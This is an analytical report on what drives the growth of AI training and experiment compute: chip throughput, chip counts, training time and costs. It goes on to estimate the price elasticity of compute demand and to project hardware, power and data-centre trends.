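Hardware's share of the growth depends on which models are counted. The compute of the exceptionally large models doubled only about every 10 months, so Moore's law could explain 41% of their growth, but that trend is based on just 16 models.

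Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It replaced the two groups with frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by training compute at release. These models' training compute grew 5.3× a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2× a year after about 2018 (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9).

One possible reason for the slowdown is that early deep learning projects were small compared with the hardware already available. Developers could increase training compute quickly by using more of that hardware, until training runs reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, hardware did little to limit training runs before 2018 but limited them more afterwards.

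### Dividing the growth since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of three factors for frontier models released since 2018:

| Factor | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | – | 100% |
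| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62 | – |

Epoch AI estimated the percentiles with a bootstrap. It drew 500 random samples from its list of models, allowing the same model to appear more than once, and refitted the trends each time. The spread of the results shows how much the growth rates depend on which models are in the dataset. Hardware's share stays between 21% and 35% even if one combines the lowest rate for chips with the highest rates for the other two factors, or the reverse. Accounting for sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to make better chips the main cause of the growth in compute.

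The three rates multiply to 3.65× a year, less than the 4.17× that Epoch AI measured directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because some models lack a figure for at least one factor. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the direct estimate. Hardware's contribution is 27% of the growth using the 3.65× rate and 24% using the 4.17× rate.

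Rising utilisation could also explain the gap. Among the 22 models with an estimate, utilisation rose 1.1× a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), which would make it about 7% of the growth. Including it brings the product to 4.0×. Epoch AI left it out because both the trend and the sample were small. Some of that 7% could reflect hardware progress, such as faster memory or 8-bit arithmetic on a chip that the dataset may still list at its 16-bit peak.

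#### Other models and starting years

Epoch AI got similar results when it looked at the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10. The biggest difference was among the top 5, where the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. Developers of the largest models seem to have relied even more on buying chips.

The total growth rate depends more on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its estimate of 4.2× a year because most of their compute went to simulating games of Go. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3× a year. At 1.41× a year per chip, hardware's share of the growth would then be 29% instead of 24%.

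Epoch AI found that starting the analysis one year earlier raises the growth in throughput per chip from 1.41× to 1.6× a year. If the other two factors stay the same, hardware's share of the growth in training compute rises from 27% to 33%.

The arrival of matrix units probably explains most of this. When a developer doesn't state the number format, Epoch AI normally assumes the model trained in 16-bit on matrix units if the chip has them. For chips without them, it assumes 32-bit if the model was published before late June 2017. A P100 in early 2017 therefore counts as 10.6 TFLOP/s and a V100 a year later as 125. A trend that starts in 2017 includes more of this one-time jump. The growth of 2.13× a year from the P100 in 32-bit to the H100 in 16-bit includes the whole jump, and is about half of 4.2× on a log scale.

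#### The uncertain growth of training time

Training time is the least settled of the three factors. In Epoch AI's decomposition, it has grown 1.53× a year since 2018, or about 13-fold in six years. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 1.4× a year, which it thinks may end around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Cottier and colleagues used a rate of 1.2× a year. Epoch AI also gives a fourfold increase over ten years, or 1.15× a year.

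These figures cover different periods and models, but they differ too much for anyone to be sure that longer runs contributed a third of the growth. Hardware's share is more certain because one can estimate it by comparing growth in throughput per chip directly with growth in total compute, regardless of how the remainder splits between more chips and longer runs.

### The leading AI supercomputers

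Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and early 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, so better chips account for about half of the growth.

Comparing the largest machines at the start and end of the period gives the same result. Summit had 27,648 chips in January 2019, and Colossus had 200,000 in March 2025. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each about 8 times as fast, so more chips and faster chips contributed almost equally to the growth in computing power.

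The share falls to about a third if one measures hardware progress per watt or per dollar. Performance per watt improved 1.34× a year, mostly because new chips were more efficient. The inflation-adjusted cost of the machines grew 1.9× a year, which implies that performance per dollar improved 1.32× a year. The cost figures are rough, because Pilz and colleagues estimated most of them from chip prices and assumed that every buyer got a 15% discount.

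### Dividing the growth by cost

Another approach is to compare the growth in compute with the growth in its cost. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5× a year. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before, and cheaper compute accounts for log 1.43 / log 5, or 22%, of the growth.

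This result is close to the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI gets from the prices of chips sold since 2023. But it is a ratio of two uncertain trends, so it is more uncertain than either. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth in compute. If costs still grew 3.5× a year, cheaper compute would account for 10% of that growth at the bottom of the interval and 30% at the top.

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) divided compute growth of 5× a year by an assumed hardware improvement of 1.4× a year, and concluded that investment grew 3.57× a year. The match with Epoch AI's 3.5× gives some support to the estimate of spending growth, but it can't confirm the hardware rate, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier work.

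Older cost data suggest a larger share for hardware. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 frontier models and found that the cost of a final training run grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9). Since compute grew 4.2× a year, this implies that compute per dollar grew 1.75× a year, accounting for 39% of the growth in compute.

This share depends heavily on Google's TPUs. Google doesn't sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make. Without the models trained on TPUs, costs grew 3.0× a year, and the share due to cheaper compute drops to 23%. The 23% is right only if compute grew as fast for the remaining 22 models as for the full set, which may not be true.

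These costs also depend on an assumption about how fast hardware improves. A training run doesn't use up its chips, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value its chips lost during the run. They assumed that a chip loses 28% of its value in a year, based on how fast price-performance had improved for 32-bit arithmetic. The trend changed little under other reasonable depreciation rates, and using cloud rental prices instead gave almost the same cost growth, 2.5× a year.

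"Cheaper compute" also covers more than chips. Chips made up only 44% of hardware and energy costs on average, and most of the rest went to other server parts and networking.

### Why hardware's share ranges from a fifth to a half

The table compares the main estimates for recent years. The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year.

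| What grew | Measure of hardware progress | Total yearly growth | Hardware growth | Hardware's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | Throughput per chip | 3.65× | 1.41× | 27% |
| Frontier language model training runs | Compute per dollar | 5× | 1.43× | 22% |
| Leading supercomputers | Throughput per chip | 2.5× | 1.6× | 51% |
| Leading supercomputers | Throughput per watt | 2.5× | 1.34× | 32% |
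| Leading supercomputers | Throughput per dollar | 2.5× | 1.32× | 30% |
| New AI chips sold | Throughput per dollar | 2.5× | 1.49× | 44% |

Hardware progress is fairly similar in every row, at 1.3× to 1.6× a year. Total growth in training compute varies much more, and hardware's share is smaller where total growth was faster.

The supercomputer figures measure operations per second, so they leave out training time. Pilz and colleagues account for training time to reconcile their trend with the growth in training compute. The performance of the leading company-owned machines, measured in whichever common number format was fastest, grew 3.0× a year. Training time grew 1.4× a year, and multiplying the two gives 4.2× a year, the same as the growth in frontier training compute.

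Three differences explain why hardware's share of growth is 51% for supercomputers but 27% for training runs. Adding 1.4× a year for longer training lowers the share from 51% to 37%. Replacing the 1.6× annual growth in throughput per chip with the 1.41× that Epoch AI found for training runs lowers it to 30%. The remaining three points come from Epoch AI's slightly higher growth rates for the number of chips and training time.

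It is less clear why throughput per chip grew faster in the supercomputers. One possible reason is that the two datasets contain different chips. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers less than 4% of Google's TPUs, while 19 of the 41 frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied were trained on TPUs. The different starting years could matter too, given how much a single year changed Epoch AI's result.

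A breakdown based on electricity use separates the effect of better chips from that of shorter number formats. Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year. Over ten years, chips became 12 times as energy-efficient, shorter formats added a factor of 8, and longer runs added a factor of 4. On a log scale, more efficient chips contributed 19% of the growth in training compute and shorter formats 16%, or about a third together.

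### The assumption of independence

Saying that better chips caused 27% of the growth assumes that the factors are independent, meaning that developers would have bought just as many chips and run them for just as long if the chips had never improved. The bootstrap can't test this assumption, because it only shows how the estimate would change with a different sample of models.

The assumption can fail when a lab has a fixed budget. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast and costs 1.5 times as much. The lab can afford only two-thirds as many chips, so its compute rises by a third. In log terms, better chips then account for 241% of the growth in compute, and the number of chips accounts for −141%. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the smaller number of chips as a separate decision when it follows directly from the higher price.

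In this example, the division gives hardware too much credit. It gives too little if cheaper compute persuades developers to buy more chips.

Better hardware can also make it practical to use more chips at once. According to OpenAI, most large projects in the mid-2010s used 10 to 100 GPUs, and adding more brought diminishing returns. OpenAI credits specialised chips, faster connections between chips and new training methods with greatly raising the number of chips that projects could use effectively in 2016 and 2017. Epoch AI's method would count the larger clusters that followed as growth in the number of chips, even though better hardware helped make them useful.

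### Would experiments divide the same way?

Hardware's share may well be larger for published experiments, because their compute has grown more slowly, at 2.53× a year in Barnett's catalogue. If the chips used for them improved at 1.41× a year, the rate Epoch AI found for final runs, hardware's log share would be 37%. At 1.6× a year, the rate for the leading supercomputers, it would be 51%. Both figures assume that researchers get new chips as quickly as the teams that do final runs or the owners of the largest machines. If a company reserves its newest chips for final runs, hardware's share would be lower for its experiments.

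Better chips contributed very little to the growth of some experiments. Neural Architecture Search, which is on OpenAI's list of training runs, was really a huge set of experiments. It used a program to design and train 12,800 small networks to find out which design worked best. This took 800 K40 chips 28 days. Compared with AlexNet, it used 400 times as many chips for 5 times as long, and each chip was only 2.7 times as fast. Better chips account for just 11% of the increase in compute on a log scale.

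The K40s were half as fast as the chips that trained Xception around the same time. The slower speed mattered less for thousands of small networks, because researchers can train each one separately on whatever chips they have.

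## Does better hardware cause larger experiments, or would researchers scale up anyway?

Better hardware probably makes experiments larger, but nobody has measured by how much. The size of the effect depends on how strongly researchers respond when compute gets cheaper. Estimates from related markets suggest that when prices fall, buyers spend roughly the same amount and get more compute. If AI researchers do the same, cheaper compute explains between 28% and 60% of the growth in experiment FLOP in Barnett's catalogue, depending on how one measures price-performance, and budgets that grew for other reasons explain the rest.

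### How chips and experiments affect each other

The most direct effect of better hardware is that the same budget buys more FLOP. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that people can use such a gain to reach the same performance for less money or better performance for the same money. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both algorithms and chips improved. A team that needed only 93% could have cut its bill by more than 99%. Experiments grow only if researchers spend at least some of the savings on more compute.

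Cheaper compute can also lead companies to spend more on it. A company that rejects an experiment at $10 million may approve it at $5 million, in which case the lower price increases its total spending.

More memory per chip can make experiments possible that a lower price per FLOP alone would not. Training with Adam, a widely used optimisation method, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, plus memory for intermediate results. A P100 with 16 GB can therefore hold at most a billion parameters, and an H100 with 80 GB about five billion. Researchers with a single chip can train a larger model on the H100, even if speed doesn't matter to them. Faster links between chips also make it possible to train larger models across several chips.

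Demand for larger experiments can also lead to better chips. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) starts from scaling laws, in which a model's error falls very slowly towards a floor as compute grows. With Lu's illustrative exponent, halving the distance to the floor takes about 60,000 times as much compute. Few could afford that on unchanged hardware, so Lu argues that the desire to keep scaling pushes engineers to keep doubling efficiency. Lu compares this to Moore's law, which worked partly as a shared expectation that guided the chip industry's investment.

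Lu doesn't estimate how strong this effect is, but chipmakers have a clear incentive to improve their chips for AI. Spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data. Nvidia has also adapted its chips to these buyers, for example by removing most of the capacity for 64-bit arithmetic from Blackwell Ultra. Hardware throughput and experiment compute could therefore grow together even if researchers never responded to prices.

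### The elasticity of compute demand

The elasticity of compute demand is the percentage rise in compute used when its price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is ε and price-performance grows by a factor g each year, then with nothing else changing:

growth in compute = g^ε

growth in spending = g^(ε − 1)

The table applies these formulas to the 2.53× yearly growth in experiment FLOP that Barnett found. The growth rates in the second and third columns use his price-performance figure of 1.3× a year. The last three columns give the share of FLOP growth, on a log scale, that cheaper compute explains at three rates of price-performance growth.

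| Elasticity | Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Share at 1.3× | Share at 1.49× | Share at 1.74× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 0.77× | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.14× | 0.88× | 14% | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.3× | 1× | 28% | 43% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.69× | 1.3× | 57% | 86% | over 100% |
| 3.5 | 2.5× | 1.9× | 99% | over 100% | over 100% |

At an elasticity of 0, researchers run the same experiments as before and spend less. At 1, they spend the same amount and get more compute. Above 1, they spend more because compute is cheaper. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

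Barnett compared the growth of compute with the growth of its cost. This method gives hardware's correct share of compute growth only if the elasticity is exactly 1. If the elasticity is 2, the true share is twice the estimate, because half of hardware's effect comes through higher spending.

For better price-performance alone to explain all the growth in experiment FLOP, the elasticity would have to be about 3.5 if price-performance grew 1.3× a year, 2.3 if it grew 1.49× and 1.7 if it grew 1.74×. These figures are not estimates of the actual elasticity, because much else also raised demand, including the success of ChatGPT and competition between companies.

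### Estimates from related markets

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) examines a proposal to replace the wasted computation in Bitcoin mining with useful work, which would raise electricity use if demand for matrix multiplication is elastic enough. Hull and Sattath knew of no estimate of that elasticity, so they turned to studies of cloud computing. One put the elasticity for Amazon's cloud service at 1.2 in 2013. Two more recent studies found lower values, one between 0.63 and 0.94 for most kinds of rented machine and the other about 0.5.

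The 1.2 comes from Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*. They found that demand was modestly elastic only in the public cloud, and extremely inelastic for buying servers or renting them the traditional way. If AI companies behave similarly, those that rent by the hour may respond more to prices than those that build their own data centres. But most of these cloud customers were probably running websites and business software, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to AI research.

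Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied a market closer to AI research, OpenRouter, where developers pay by the token to use language models. Several companies there often serve the same open model at different prices. A simple regression of usage on price gave an elasticity of 0.55, but this understates the effect of price because better models cost more and attract more users. When they compared companies serving the same model on the same day, and adjusted for lasting differences between those companies, the elasticity rose to 1.11, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

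Demirer and colleagues explain that even 1.11 is too high for the market as a whole, because it includes customers who only switched to a cheaper provider. Some of this switching was automatic, since OpenRouter's software can choose a provider partly by price.

The long-run response could be much larger, because firms take time to find uses for a cheaper technology, and daily price changes can't capture that. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, while token use grew enormously. The average price customers paid per token stayed fairly constant because they moved to better models as old ones became cheaper. Researchers who always want to work near the frontier might respond to cheaper compute the same way.

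Labs also need people to design and interpret experiments, which affects how much extra compute they can use. A textbook formula for a company that combines two inputs makes this precise:

elasticity of compute demand = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is compute's share of research costs, σ measures how easily compute can replace researchers' work, and η is the elasticity of demand for research itself. At OpenAI, s was about half in 2025, judging by its projected R&D compute and reported R&D expenses.

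*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ in two ways. In its baseline model, compute and researchers' work are strong substitutes. In an alternative model, where experiments have to grow along with frontier models, σ is close to zero. If σ is zero and s is a half, the elasticity of demand for research would have to be 2 for the elasticity of demand for compute to reach 1, and 7 for it to reach 3.5. Under the alternative model, researchers might also scale up regardless of prices, because an idea tested only on small models may not work in the large ones that companies want to release.

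### What a profit-maximising company would do

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the demand for training compute from theory. They model a company with no competitors that trains a language model and sells its output. The company chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells. If a dollar buys E FLOP, then:

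cost in dollars = (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

The first term is the cost of training, and the second is the cost of serving customers. Adding parameters and data improves the model only if both grow together, and quality rises in proportion to n^α, with α about 0.3. A parameter γ describes how much customers value further improvements. The price they will pay rises linearly with quality at γ = −1, but only logarithmically at γ = 0.

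Hao and Merrill's theorems imply that when the company has plenty of data, the optimal training FLOP grows no faster than E^(2/(1 + αγ)). Its elasticity with respect to E is therefore at most 2 when γ = 0 and at most 2.86 when γ = −1.

Those limits are loose, as Hao and Merrill suspected. When compute is cheap enough, the cost of serving customers hardly affects the choice of model size, so the company mainly weighs revenue against a training cost proportional to n²/E. At γ = −1, a better model raises both the price and the number of tokens sold, so revenue grows as n^(2α). The most profitable n² then grows as E^(1/(1 − α)), an elasticity of 1.43. At γ = 0, revenue grows only with the square of a logarithm, and the elasticity is close to 1. If compute per dollar grows at Barnett's 1.3× a year and experiments respond to price as final runs do in this model, then with an elasticity between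 1 and 1.43, cheaper compute would explain 28% to 40% of the growth in experiment FLOP.

The prediction is very different for a company that has run out of training data. The amount of data then determines the best model size, so the elasticity is zero and better chips only reduce the cost of training.

Hao and Merrill conclude that, at γ = 0, training compute is growing faster than is profitable. The direct solution above supports this conclusion, because it implies that spending should hardly grow at all when γ = 0. Their own argument doesn't establish it, because they compare a limit on spending growth, 4.11× a year, with FLOP growth, 5× a year. According to Epoch AI, training costs have grown only 3.5× a year, which is within the limit.

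In the model, a company also has reasons to scale up without better chips. Hao and Merrill assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which makes every dollar of training more valuable. With no hardware progress, spending could still grow nearly fivefold a year if γ = −1, but it would barely grow if γ = 0. The model leaves out competition, which could push spending higher.

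### Chip sales since 2023

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 6× a year in 2023, although performance per dollar hardly improved between then and mid-2024. If performance per dollar improved 6% a year, it could produce sixfold growth only if the elasticity were about 31. Epoch AI links the surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which made companies want far more compute at any price.

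Epoch AI's quarterly figures show how the pattern changed afterwards:

| Period | Compute sold per quarter | Spending per quarter | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 4.0× | 4.1× | 0.98× |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2024 | 3.6× | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.8× | 1.6× | 1.8× |

The first row covers only nine months, so its yearly rates are even higher. Spending grew slowest when performance per dollar improved fastest. If demand had been highly elastic and nothing else had changed, spending would have grown fastest then.

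The average stayed flat in 2023 despite some hardware progress. At the start of that year, an H100 gave 27% more performance per dollar than an A100, and it had faster memory and faster links to other chips. The average didn't rise because the group of chips that includes most of Google's TPUs, which are cheap for their performance, fell from 31% of spending to 13%. But even if performance per dollar had risen by 27%, explaining sixfold growth would require an elasticity of 7.5.

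Supply limits are a more serious problem for this comparison. During a shortage, sales measure how many chips manufacturers can make, not how many buyers want at the going price. Sales in 2023 may have grown only as fast as Nvidia and its suppliers could expand production, and growth may have slowed later because doubling a large output is harder than doubling a small one. So the sales record shows that demand can surge without better price-performance, but we can't use it to estimate the elasticity. Sales also combine chips for research with chips for serving customers.

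Rental prices for H100s rose by about 30% between January and May 2026, while AI companies kept increasing their compute. Price and quantity can rise together only if demand has grown. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that demand for running models may soon exceed supply, especially for AI agents that handle long texts, and that this would push prices up. If paying customers bid up the price of using better chips, those chips don't make experiments larger.

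### The H20 in China

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on chip exports to China. Its peak performance per dollar is about a third of the H100's, but buyers still spent about $18.5 billion on H20s between the start of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly spending rose 2.5-fold in the first year, while performance per dollar stayed almost the same.

The H20 purchases are hard to reconcile with a very high price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 3.5, buyers who spent $18.5 billion at the H20's price per unit of performance would have spent about $250 billion at the H100's. That is more than two and a half times what all buyers of the H100 and H200 spent over the same seven quarters. At an elasticity of 2, they would have spent a more believable $53 billion, and at 1, the same $18.5 billion.

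This calculation understates the H20's value by treating it as a slow H100. The H20 has more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100, which helps in running trained models, so companies that bought H20s to serve customers got better value than the peak figures suggest. The purchases are weaker evidence about elasticity if the true price gap was less than threefold, and they are little evidence about experiments if many of the chips went to inference.

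Sales then fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third. Performance per dollar had not changed, so the price of compute can't explain the drop. Government restrictions probably caused it.

### GPT-5 and the size of final runs

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though its chips were improving and its R&D compute budget was growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to the methods behind reasoning models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result after cutting pretraining to $20 million.

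Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, training data and compute for the necessary experiments. Testing these methods takes more compute on a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model quickly, because Anthropic's models were better at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

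Like GPT-5, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 had. With price-performance improving 1.49× a year, the same budget would have bought 2.7 times as much compute by the end of that period. Developers of these models may therefore have barely increased their spending on final training runs.

Better hardware doesn't force developers to make their final training runs larger, but the same episode is compatible with hardware having a strong effect on experiments. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI used a larger share of its compute for experiments because the new methods needed so much testing, and any extra capacity from better chips could have gone to that testing.

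### Researchers with limited hardware

If hardware limits the size of experiments, researchers with fewer or slower chips should run smaller ones. Chinese companies provide some evidence. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in saying so, however, and DeepSeek also found ways to save compute. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a restricted version of the H100. Meta used 30.8 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse.

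Companies with less compute don't seem to give up experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Like OpenAI, they spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, though they could have tried to copy their rivals' methods and put nearly all their compute into final runs. This suggests that companies scale their experiments up and down with their total compute, as one would expect if capacity limits experiments. But MiniMax and Z.ai have less money as well as worse access to chips, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Chinese companies can also get around the export limits by smuggling chips or renting them through the cloud.

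University researchers are a better test in one respect, because many can't simply buy more chips. The surveys of conference papers show that typical projects gained capacity at least partly by adopting faster chips. But the papers don't include enough detail to determine whether researchers then ran larger experiments or finished the same ones sooner.

Some researchers don't need more hardware. Barnett calculated that half of the innovations in his catalogue would still have been possible if a law had capped hardware capacity at that of eight H100s, or total FLOP at the amount used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The other half used more compute than such a cap would have allowed, although some of their developers might have managed with less.

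### How to measure the effect

A convincing study would compare research groups that received a new generation of chips at different times while their budgets stayed the same. Suppose a university replaces the V100s in one computing cluster with A100s in January and those in another the following January. During the year in between, the groups on the second cluster show what would have happened without the new chips. A regression could estimate the effect from many such upgrades:

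log (FLOP per experiment) = group effect + month effect + β × log (peak throughput per chip) + error

The group effect removes lasting differences between groups, such as a preference for large models, and the month effect removes changes that affect everyone, such as a new research trend. Demirer and colleagues used the same approach to compare prices for the same model on the same day.

The outcome has to be FLOP per experiment, because a group that keeps its chips busy for the same number of hours will use more total FLOP on faster chips, whatever its researchers decide. A β of 1 would mean that researchers made each experiment larger in proportion to chip speed. A β of 0 would mean that they ran more experiments of the same size or finished earlier.

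"The same budget" also needs a definition. If each group keeps the same number of chips, the study measures the effect of speed and memory. With a fixed amount of money instead, a group may get fewer of the new chips because they cost more. The second version is closer to the choice most labs face, and its regression would need to use hardware capacity instead of throughput per chip.

Several things could bias the result:

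- Groups that plan large experiments may push to get new chips first. A lottery for early access would prevent this, and so would delivery dates that depend only on purchasing contracts.
- Groups that expect new chips may postpone their largest runs until the chips arrive, which would exaggerate the effect. Researchers could check for an unusual dip in the months before each upgrade.
- When some groups move to the new cluster, the others may get more time on the old one and enlarge their own experiments, which would hide part of the effect.
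- Published papers leave out failed runs. The software that assigns jobs to chips records all of them, so its logs would be a better source.

The study would also need to be fairly large. Projects in Barnett's catalogue typically fall about a factor of ten above or below the trend in FLOP, while an A100 has only 2.5 times the peak 16-bit throughput of a V100. With this much variation, a simple comparison would need about 100 projects on each type of chip to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, even if experiments grew in proportion to throughput. Comparing each research group with its own earlier work would reduce the number needed, because much of the variation is probably between groups.

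A study with fixed budgets can't show whether cheaper compute attracts more money. Testing this requires a change in the price of compute that is unrelated to demand for AI research. US export controls come close, because they raised the price of performance for Chinese companies but not for their American rivals. If the companies disclosed their experiment budgets, researchers could compare how the two groups' budgets changed after each new restriction. They would have to allow for stockpiled chips, smuggling and cloud rental, which all weaken the controls' effect.

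Randomised trials would avoid most of these problems. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* describes plans for trials to measure how far compute can replace researchers' work. If such a trial gave randomly chosen teams more compute and recorded the size of every run, it could also show how much of the extra capacity goes into larger experiments.

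## What would experiment compute do if only the hardware improved?

If researchers' budgets stayed the same and only the hardware improved, experiment compute would grow about three- to fivefold in four years. Barnett found that the compute used in published experiments grew 2.53× a year, which compounds to 41-fold over four years.

Better chips, more chips and longer runs all increase experiment compute, but they have different limits. A lab can run short of money or electricity for more chips while the chips themselves keep improving, and runs may stop getting longer before either shortage occurs. Forecasters who extend a single growth rate assume that all three will continue at their past pace.

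### Four years at recent rates

Epoch AI's growth rates for final training runs since 2018 give very different results depending on which factors keep growing:

| What keeps growing | Yearly growth | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput per chip | 1.41× | 4× |
| Throughput and number of chips | 2.38× | 32× |
| Throughput, number of chips and training time | 3.65× | 177× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 302× |

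The last two rows estimate the same growth, but their yearly rates differ by 14%, which compounds to a 70% difference over four years. By the direct measure, a developer that relied only on better chips would have about 1/75 of the compute it would have had if its compute had followed the trend.

Nobody has measured these rates for experiments, so applying them there is an assumption. The rate for chips probably carries over best, because researchers use the same families of chips for both purposes. The rate for training time carries over worst. Barnett's catalogue gives no good reason to think that experiments have been getting longer, and longer experiments can't add to a company's total compute if its chips are already busy. If each experiment takes 1.5 times as long, the company can run only two-thirds as many.

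The result also depends on what stays the same while the hardware improves:

| What stays the same | Yearly growth in compute | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.41× | 4.0× |
| Electrical power | 1.34× | 3.2× |
| Budget, at Barnett's price-performance rate | 1.3× | 2.9× |
| Budget, at Epoch AI's rate since 2023 | 1.49× | 4.9× |

At the two fixed-budget rates, researchers would need 9 to 14 years to get the 41-fold growth that Barnett's trend gives in four years. Future growth may be slower than even these rates, because number formats can't keep getting shorter.

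The fixed-budget figures apply to a lab that rents its compute. A company that buys chips would see faster growth for a few years, because it bought its older chips when it was spending much less. For example, if its spending has grown 1.7× a year but then stays flat, its chips last five years, and price-performance improves 1.49× a year, its fleet's computing power would still grow about eightfold in four years of flat spending. Epoch AI also expects that AI companies could keep adding compute for years on flat budgets.

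### Training time

Epoch AI expects training time to stop growing around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to choose when to start training. Starting early allows a longer run, but starting late allows better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35×, which gives:

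best length = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Better algorithms are the main reason to keep runs short. If hardware alone improved, the same formula would give a run length of 3.3 years, and developers could keep lengthening their runs well past 2027.

If training time stops growing, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 3× a year, instead of 1.69×, to keep the compute used in final runs growing 4.17× a year. Epoch AI suggests they might do this by building clusters faster or spreading a run across several clusters.

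Experiments are far from this limit. Most of those in Barnett's catalogue with known hardware needed between half a day and 16 days at peak throughput. Researchers also have reason to keep experiments short, because they often need one result before designing the next test.

### Power

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends of 2019 to 2025 to estimate what the leading AI supercomputer would look like in June 2030. It would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors generate. So far, the largest sites have kept up with the extrapolation:

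| | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation for June 2026 | 500,000 | 0.6 GW |
| Largest sites in November 2026 | 1.5 million (Colossus 2) | 1.04 GW (New Carlisle) |
| Extrapolation for June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW |
| Largest sites planned for early 2028 | 3.7 million (Meta Hyperion) | 2.26 GW (Fairwater Wisconsin) |
| Extrapolation for June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW |

Colossus 2 has about twice the computing power that the trend implies for November 2026. The figure for its computing power comes from Epoch AI's dashboard, and the power capacity figures for actual and planned sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

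The 2030 machine would need nearly nine times as much power as New Carlisle, or about seven times as much counting New Carlisle's cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 9 GW in 2029, a year ahead of the extrapolation. The planned sites imply a longer doubling time of about 16 months, but Epoch AI lists only those where construction has begun. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so work on a machine for 2030 could start as late as 2028.

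Pilz and colleagues still expect power to be the main constraint, because no industrial site has ever needed several gigawatts. They think this constraint will push companies to split training runs across locations, as Google and OpenAI reportedly already have.

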